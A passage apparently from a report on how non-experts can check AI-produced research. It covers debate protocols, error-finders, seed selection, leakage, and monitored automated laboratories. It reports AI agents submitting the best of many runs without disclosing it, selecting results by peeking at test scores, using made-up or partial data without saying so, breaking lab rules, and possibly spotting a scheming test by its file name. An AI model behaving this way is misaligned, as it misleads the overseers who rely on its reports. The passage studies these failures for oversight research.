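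1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore, it has none.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two statements is false. But anyone who could reliably say which one, for any X, could use that ability to find the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would cause trouble. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is reassuring. But they think that dishonest debaters could construct arguments for all of their physics questions that a judge could not tell from honest ones. The judge would see almost the same thing in both cases:

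| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender says | An error is unlikely enough that you should trust the conclusion | The same |
| What the opponent says | There is probably an error, but I can't say where | The same |
| What happens when the judge checks a step | It holds | It almost always holds |

Honest arguments in these debates were long too. Two honest trees had roughly 20 to 30 claims even though the debaters had expanded only part of them. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A gap this small matters because an argument with 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to be right, has only a 29% chance of being right as a whole. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to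 ask, and the judges in the studies above were far less than 99% accurate.

This greatly reduces what debate can establish. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have only a practical amount of computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class of problems where the judge can check a written proof directly with the help of random choices. The debaters can still write the proof, but the judge can no longer safely skip most of it. In practice, a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it.

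Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a claim even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. They may rely on experience or on concepts that would take a very long time to explain. Machine learning researchers are often in this position. Suppose an AI system reports that method M improves accuracy by 15 points, and an experienced critic is sure that such a gain is impossible. If the critic can't say whether the fault is in the data, the training script or the scoring code, a non-expert judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong.

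### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice, now called the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the bad one and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates how likely the main claim is to be true.
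2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice receives a payment, which can be negative, based on whether Bob's new probabilities fit the earlier estimate.
5. Alice picks the subclaim to debate next, and they return to the second step with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
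6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Let p be Bob's earlier estimate for a claim and p′ the probability that the new estimates imply for it. Alice's expected payment in that round is proportional to

a × (p′ − p),

where a is 1 if Alice said that the estimate was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

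Suppose the claim is true, but Bob dishonestly gives it a 20% probability. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply 95%, Alice profits from the difference. Bob can avoid this only by also underrating a subclaim, which Alice can pick for the next round. Eventually Bob must either give honest probabilities or have the human judge check his answer. The stakes rise each round so that Alice's eventual gain outweighs any earlier losses.

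Suppose the claim is false because of one bad step among 1,000, and nobody knows which. Alice splits the steps into ten groups of 100. Bob says that one group contains an error and gives each group a 10% chance of containing it. Alice can't tell which group it is, so most of the time the chosen group is sound and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another split, it is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore has little to gain from hiding an error that even Alice can't find.

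The main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can earn at least a known minimum on average, whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. The second, soundness, is that for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payment low, even if the argument is unstable.

Soundness holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The computing power that Bob needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per split. One factor in it is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the ten groups above would be hard to use. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so in practice training would have to find such a Bob.

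Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. Suppose someone changes the correct answers to the subclaims at random, so that each one changes with probability at most ε. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for any ε and any way of making these changes,

probability that the answer to the main claim changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means a more stable argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the main claim is that most studies support it. That claim becomes false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Choosing that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25% chance of changing and always overturns the claim, so ρ is 4.

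The July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is to be true given the answers to others). The new definition uses marginal probabilities, which describe how likely each subclaim is to be true overall. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the preprint's three authors, found and fixed the error.

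There is little evidence yet that AI systems can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. In a sample debate, they stayed near 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the theory. They used models far weaker than current ones and did not test obfuscated arguments.

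### Why the weakest-link rule is the hard case

Ought chose the weakest-link rule to avoid accepting false claims, but the rule is as unstable as a rule can be, so it makes a large tree take the most work to check. If a claim depends on 50 steps, making one wrong at random gives each step only a 2% chance of changing but always overturns the claim, so ρ is 50. Prover-estimator debate therefore gives no useful guarantee for a true claim that rests on a long chain of steps under this rule.

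Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make the connection explicit with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates ρ, the claim's sensitivity to errors in those answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which subclaim is wrong. The protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate.

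The table adapts their example, in which a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and adds a weakest-link tree for comparison.

| What Alice says | Supporting items that must be wrong if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | At least 1 | At least 2% |
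| All 50 steps hold, and the claim needs every one | At least 1 | At least 2% |

Splitting repeatedly makes the difference much larger. After d rounds of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and Bob splits three times, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each split produced 99 subclaims, checking everything at the bottom would take about 970,000 judgments. But if each split produced ten subclaims and the claim depended on all ten, the chance would be 1 in 1,000 with only 1,000 claims at the bottom, so Bob might as well check them all.

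Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who recognises the bad step from experience, and debate is probably most useful in that case.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one of the AI systems is truthful. Its checker questions a single AI and repeatedly restores it to a saved state, so that its answer to one question can't depend on the others. In one experiment the checker needed a median of about 76 spot checks, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million queries. But the method has much the same restriction as the previous approach, because it works only for formally specified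 computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong.

Beth Barnes praised the formal work in the first version of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments in methods that split problems recursively. A procedure can always avoid accepting false arguments by rejecting everything suspicious. The problem posed in 2020 was how to distinguish false arguments from honest ones that are also long and fragile, and the new protocol rejects both.

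The researchers behind the protocol largely agreed. They hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because they thought most later studies had been too weak to detect the problem. According to the paper, the protocol can also reject a true claim even when both debaters know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this mainly with mathematical proofs, where debaters could use a computer proof checker instead. They hope empirical science, which usually combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, will be more stable.

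How far this hope applies to machine learning depends on how researchers design their studies. In the running example, the root claim depends on all of (a) to (d), so it is unstable, though with so few steps a reviewer can check them all. Suppose the laboratory instead repeats the comparison nine times from different random starting points, and M wins eight times. The claim that M wins most of the time is false only if at least four of those eight results are wrong, so checking one of the eight at random would expose a false claim at least half the time. Barnes similarly suggested that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. However, nine runs that share a test set are not fully independent, because a flaw in the test set could invalidate all of them.

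### Proposing errors and checking them

Judges can also rule only on specific errors that someone else has proposed, instead of on every step. Nie and colleagues' error-finder, OSVerify, works this way. A language model called the proposer reads the whole solution, splits it into two parts, and usually splits each of those again. It looks for errors in the whole and in every part. Another model, the validator, then decides whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It votes 16 times on each error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any one error gets enough "serious" votes.

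Judging only the proposer's objections, instead of every step, greatly reduces the number of judgements that can go wrong. On one set of 200 solutions, the proposer raised 672 possible errors, or about 3.4 per solution. If a judge wrongly upheld 5% of baseless objections, a sound solution with four of them would be accepted about 81% of the time. If the judge had to approve each of 50 steps with the same error rate, a sound solution would be accepted about 8% of the time.

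The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. All three columns use gpt-oss-120b, and the last uses a validator with extra training in recognising serious errors.

| Test set | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
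| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions left for people to review by 46%, or 57% with the trained validator. These figures are slightly too high, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested OSVerify on. When they set a threshold for the Putnam problems in advance, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of 50 valid ones.

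Separating the two jobs doesn't help with errors that the proposer misses, since the validator can only confirm errors that the proposer raises. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything that the proposer could find, so training it didn't help. On the research problems, more than a third of the invalid solutions still passed. Stronger models would presumably do better, since Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak ones to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. In a separate case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft number theory paper that its human authors and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

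Unlike the judges in factored evaluation, both of OSVerify's models always receive the full problem and solution, because earlier work found that judging pieces in isolation can produce false alarms. The results also come from mathematics, where an error is usually easier to define than in a machine learning experiment.

The weakest-link rule can also reject papers whose mistakes are fixable. OSVerify found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after corrections. A strict weakest-link rule would have rejected all 11. When a reviewer wants to know whether to believe the root claim, a rejected step should probably prompt an attempt at repair before a final verdict.

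A single objection may also provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges decided whether a stronger model had correctly solved programming and logic problems. The judges saw the problem, the answer, and arguments from the model that wrote the answer. In the debates, they also saw arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

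Adding the critic raised the judges' macro-F1 score by about 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate and cost less to run.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of just summarising it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judges did much less checking after receiving the critic's response. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the study had no human judges.

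The condition about checking is still a useful warning for non-expert reviewers, who may be especially inclined to defer to a confident critic. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. A laboratory could test human judges by giving them papers with known errors and a mix of real and baseless objections, then recording how often the judges look at the evidence before they accept an objection.

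## Flaws that lie between steps

Debate, spot checks and proposed errors can all direct a judge to a bad step. They help much less when the flaw lies between steps. In that case, a competent judge who checked each listed step alone would pass them all, even though the root claim is unsupported.

In terms of probabilities, let C be the listed claims, R the root claim and H a fact about the study that no judge sees. Then

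P(R | C) is high, but P(R | C, H) is low.

The judge for the root step sees only C, so a high answer is correct. If H is missing from the judge's materials, careful reading doesn't help. The film banned in China was different because the gap was visible in the materials that judge had, so a more careful reader could have caught it.

### The best of 20 runs

Chance affects how well a model trains. The program starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually get slightly different scores.

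Suppose that in the running example these scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and that method M has no effect, so scores average 70.0 with or without it. The laboratory trains the baseline once and gets 70.0. It then trains with M 20 times, using a different seed each time, and reports only the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.5 points (1.87 × 0.8). The laboratory can therefore report 71.5 for M against 70.0 for the baseline.

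| Runs with M | Average lead of the best run over a single baseline run, if M does nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |

If the laboratory ran each method once, chance would give M a lead of 1.5 points or more about 9% of the time. If it compared M's best of 20 runs with a single run of the other method, chance would produce a lead that large about half the time and would put M ahead in 20 of every 21 comparisons.

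Subclaims (a) to (d) are all true in this example. The two scores are real, both models used the same data, the test set does not overlap the training data, and the code computes accuracy. The numbers would also pass a check on where they came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that their checker can certify a number even if the experiment behind it is flawed.

An experienced judge of the root step would want to know how many runs there were, but the materials don't include that number. A laboratory whose 71.5 was an average over many runs could submit the same four subclaims, and a judge who sees only those has to treat both laboratories alike. Rejecting both would be safe, but a judge this strict would reject almost everything, because every claim tree leaves some facts out.

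Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much choosing the best seed inflates AUC on 2,047 datasets in table form. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.045 on average, and raised it on 92% of the datasets. In a separate experiment, Roth found smaller gains for random forests, a common type of model, rising from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with 100. The gain almost vanished at 5,000 rows or more, but Roth used a different group of datasets for those sizes than for the smaller ones. It is unclear how far these figures apply to text or images.

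AI agents also select their best runs in practice. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of its gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the study, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the selection that the task did not allow.

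Other agents have behaved better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two case studies in which researchers read all the code and the raw model output. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of 11 people had expected the agent to select favourable results. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Two cases can't show how common selective reporting is, but they suggest that it isn't inevitable.

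### What two AI research systems did

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such flaws under controlled conditions. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a new task because a system might do well on a familiar one by reproducing published solutions from memory. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a model that could predict the answers.

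To see whether the systems favoured easy benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets with meaningless names and asked them to choose four. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list, however hard they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best existing score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups rose from 18% to 47%.

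To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong without telling the systems, so a model that had not seen those labels should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in 4 of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues traced these scores to its use of only part of the data, or of examples it had made up, which its papers sometimes didn't mention. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time.

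Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged the test so that one would look worse. They found no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first, while The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures in 30% to 60% of its runs, depending on the set-up.

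The clearest failure was post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing the test results. Both systems try several candidate experiments, and a component in each picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues gave this component sets of five candidates, ranked by their results on the training data and on the validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between models. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else the same. A component that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices.

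| System | Chose the top-ranked candidate, original test scores | Chose it after the reversal | Chose the bottom-ranked candidate, original test scores | Chose it after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A paper from either system can therefore report a true test score that is high partly because the system used test scores to choose what to report. Developers could prevent this by hiding the test scores from the component that makes that choice. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on much weaker models than today's, but Epoch's results from October 2026 suggest that better models have not solved the problem.

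Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they prepared 200 projects, half of which contained it. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the trace log, which is the full record of what the system ran.

| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Projects without the pitfall wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
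|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Audits based on the papers alone were barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs helped a great deal, but the audits still raised many false alarms. If the four audits made independent mistakes, a project with none of the pitfalls would pass all four only about 23% of the time.

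The auditor was always a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the study doesn't show what a non-expert could do with the same logs. Luo and colleagues also told the auditor which pitfall to look for and how to recognise it. They added the rarer pitfalls to some projects by hand, which may have made those cases easier to spot. Newer models would probably be more accurate, though they might also have to audit subtler mistakes.

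### How common data leakage is

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information in training that it shouldn't have, or when the test differs from the situation the claim is about. Either can make a model look better than it is.

Leakage is sometimes a flaw in a single step. If the training data contains copies of test problems, subclaim (c) is false and a search for overlap can show it. But a search for copies can miss other leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) discusses datasets in which the same people appear in both the training and the test data. Even if no image appears twice, the model may do well partly because it has seen these people before. Such leakage often goes unnoticed because it produces no visible error, only unusually good results.

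Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list draws on 41 reviews. Twenty of them also give the number of papers they examined, and in those reviews leakage affected 560 of 1,014 papers, or about 55%. The share varied from 18 of 122 papers in a review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

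This is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found leakage and covers scientists who apply machine learning in other fields, not researchers who develop new training methods. But nobody has checked most published papers, and the team behind the list suggests in an AI Snake Oil newsletter post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, that the total is a vast underestimate.

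Leakage can reverse a conclusion. Four papers in political science reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another, the model's inputs included stand-ins for the outcome it was meant to predict. After corrections, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

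### Adding the missing claim

Defenders of factored evaluation can reply that these flaws lie between steps only because the claim tree is incomplete. In the running example, someone could add a fifth subclaim:

- (e) Both methods had the same number of attempts.

The judge for (e) receives the trace log, counts 20 runs with M and one run of the baseline, and rejects the step. Lay readers answer matching questions like this one well. The flaw between steps is now a flaw in a single step, so the root claim fails under the weakest-link rule.

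There is some evidence that this works. Luo and colleagues' auditors did much better with the logs, and Kapoor and Narayanan have written a template, the model info sheet, in which researchers give the exact arguments needed to rule out leakage. They say it would have exposed the problem in all four papers on civil war. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a more basic case, in which one research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none of the successes could be verified. Instructions to the agent did not fix this, but building verification into the system did.

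Researchers working with Anthropic have built many such checks into an automated laboratory. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described it in August 2026. Its AI agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in other language models. Each method goes through these stages:

1. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method, the data and the training settings, but contains no results.
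2. The system freezes the paper, so the agent can't change its explanation to suit the results.
3. One AI monitor reads the code to check that it follows the rules. Another compares the code with the paper, and rejects the method if they differ materially or if the paper omits something needed to repeat the run.
4. The agent trains the model within a fixed budget of about 30 minutes on one processor.
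5. A separate program scores the trained model. It refuses to score code that the monitors haven't approved, and any change to the code requires new approval.

The agents never see the test examples, and the operating system blocks their access to the held-out data. After the runs, another monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 attempts (2.4%) for breaking the rules. None of the methods they reported as successes was among these. The true number of violations may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

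A non-expert could check some of this directly, such as whether the system froze a paper before its score appeared. Comparing the code with the paper takes more skill, and here an AI model did it.

Even in this laboratory, selection affected one of the main comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers and found that the agents won on all seven problems that people had proposed ideas for. But the agents' score was the best from roughly 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would exceed their true level by about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement noise. Checking each method separately wouldn't reveal this bias, because it comes from picking the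 highest of many scores.

They handled selection better in a behavioural audit of the trained models. They used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then judged the winner with the audit, which had not been used to make the choice. The model trained with the chosen method did better than the untrained one in almost every case.

### Knowing which claim to add

Chen and colleagues could build these checks because they already knew what might go wrong. Someone who knows about random seeds can easily write subclaim (e), but a non-expert reviewer would probably not think of it.

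It is also not quite the right claim. Suppose the laboratory runs both methods 20 times and reports the best score of each, so (e) is true, and M leaves the average score unchanged but makes training less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points instead of 0.4. The best run with M will then beat the best baseline run by about 0.7 points on average. A better subclaim would say that both scores are averages over all runs, but whoever writes it has to understand why the first version fails.

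The word "attempts" is also unclear. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing early results, including the model and its version, the number of samples per condition, the time or text allowed for reasoning, and the rules for combining and excluding runs. A tree might need a separate claim for each choice. An honest count of runs could also miss attempts made on another computer or before the log began.

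Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, is the usual remedy in other sciences, but it works less well when the data comes from a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that anyone could run analyses on an available model until they found the result they wanted, then register the plan. It proposes registering a plan for the next model instead. Chen and colleagues' laboratory avoids part of the problem because a separate program controls the scoring. But freezing each paper doesn't limit how many methods an agent can try, so a reviewer still needs the full list of attempts.

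Experts can also focus on the wrong claims. Roth points out that standard references emphasise a form of leakage in which researchers rescale the data before separating the training and test sets. In Roth's experiments, this and similar mistakes raised AUC by 0.005 at most, while choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040. A checklist based on those references could lead judges to spend their time on rescaling and overlook how the configuration was chosen.

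AI systems may introduce flaws that no checklist covers yet. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the name and behave well because of it. This could happen even if the questions were fair and the scoring correct, and few human researchers would think to add the claim that the file name does not reveal the test's purpose.

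Comparing every claim with every other claim would find only conflicts between claims that are already on the list. In the best-of-20 example, no two subclaims conflict. The comparison would also be a lot of work, since the complete lists for FactReview had about 122 claims per paper, which makes 7,381 pairs.

These problems limit the reply but don't defeat it. A good claim about the number of runs would suit almost any paper that compares two training methods, so a standard list of claims should let reviewers check for most well-known flaws as ordinary steps, as long as the records exist. Published research often lacks them. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined 101 papers and found that almost half gave too little information for others to reproduce the work easily. AI research systems have an advantage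 here because they can record everything they run with little effort.

A standard list will not include flaws that nobody has described yet or flaws that depend on the details of one study. Finding these probably requires a reader, such as an expert or a strong AI model, to go through the whole study and ask what is missing. Non-experts could then check each claim this reader makes against the records.

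### Ten studies that share an assumption

A similar problem, called correlated evidence, can arise when reviewers combine several studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI system has produced ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

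Suppose, for example, that a study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Each such report favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If ten independent studies all report "safe", the combined ratio is 3^10, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, and that in this case each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether the model is safe or not. If the model is safe, the chance that all ten report "safe" is still 0.9^10. If it is unsafe, they can all do so either because ten working studies were wrong or because the assumption failed. The ratio becomes

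0.9^10 / (0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 10.

| Studies that all report "safe" | Ratio if they are independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

For a reviewer who starts at even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000 if the studies are independent, but only to 1 in 11 if they share the assumption. More studies of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 10 to 1, because they cannot rule out that the assumption is false.

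Judges who each assess one study would not notice this, because they could all correctly conclude that their study is sound and moderately favours "safe". The error comes from multiplying their answers together. The weakest-link rule doesn't help either, since no study is bad and the rule doesn't account for how the studies depend on one another.

A reviewer can help here too by listing the shared assumption as a separate claim, which researchers can then test. Reducing the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio to about 100 to 1. One more study that favours "safe" by 3 to 1 and does not rely on the assumption would raise the original 10 to 1 ratio to 30 to 1. Either would raise the ratio more than another hundred studies that rely on the assumption.

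It is again hard to know what to list. Some shared assumptions are obvious, for example when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues expect others to stay hidden, especially in AI-written research, where one model may have written all the papers and human reviewers may share the same biases. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't become unreliable at once.

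Checking the studies in pairs might not reveal the connection, because a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, someone could toss two fair coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

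Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up difficult judgements have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated answers. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the parts are true. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, which requires estimating how the studies depend on one another. In prover-estimator debate, one of the AI systems estimates this, but there is little evidence yet that models can do it well.

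Using fewer studies would make the dependencies simpler, but reviewers would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second system would see only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies, and its success would measure how much the new studies had captured. People would have much less to check. However, the new studies could reproduce the original conclusions accurately and still rest on the same false assumption.

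## Choices of metric, baseline and question

Even when a claim tree has no flaw inside or between its steps, a framing choice can make the root claim answer a different question from the one readers need answered.

In the best-of-20 example, where the flaw lay between steps, a judge who learned about the other 19 runs would stop believing that M helps. In a badly framed study, the judge could learn every fact about the experiments and still be right to accept the root claim. Let R be the root claim, H everything that happened in the study, and U the conclusion that readers want to act on. Then

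P(R | H) is high, but P(U | H) is low.

The wording of the root claim partly determines which problem a study has. "M makes a model better at judging maths solutions" is broad, so a test made of school exercises leaves it partly unsupported. If the author narrows it to "M raises accuracy on this test from 70.0 to 71.5", the same evidence supports it fully. The tree then no longer covers the gap between the test result and the broad claim, so no judge is responsible for checking it. The weakest-link rule encourages authors to narrow their claims this way, because narrower claims are easier to defend.

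### A shortcut and an old baseline

Suppose the narrower claim is true, both scores are averages over 20 runs, and every step passes. Suppose also that half the solutions in the test come from one AI system, which is correct 75% of the time, and half from another, which is correct 25% of the time. A model that recognised each system's writing style and ignored the mathematics could score 75%, more than 71.5%. Perhaps M only made the model slightly better at recognising style. If so, and the laboratory uses the model to check the first system's work, it would tend to approve everything, including the quarter that is wrong.

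The baseline can mislead in a similar way. Suppose another laboratory published method N last year, and N scores 74.0 on the same test. Training with M still beats training without it, 71.5 to 70.0, but anyone choosing a method should use N. A judge who sees only those two scores cannot know that N exists.

Both problems are familiar in machine learning. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) cite audits that found systematic overoptimism due to weak baselines, selective reporting, shortcuts and fragile benchmarks. They argue that people can often check whether research is locally correct, but that no single automatic score reliably measures its value, which may take years to become clear. Their system, which turns a hypothesis into a draft paper, checks that the required files exist and fit together, and leaves people to judge whether the science is true.

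### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, shows how much can depend on framing even when the researchers are careful and open. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for future AI systems smarter than their human supervisors.

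The study measures success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score).

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

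Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents could invent methods, run experiments, share findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

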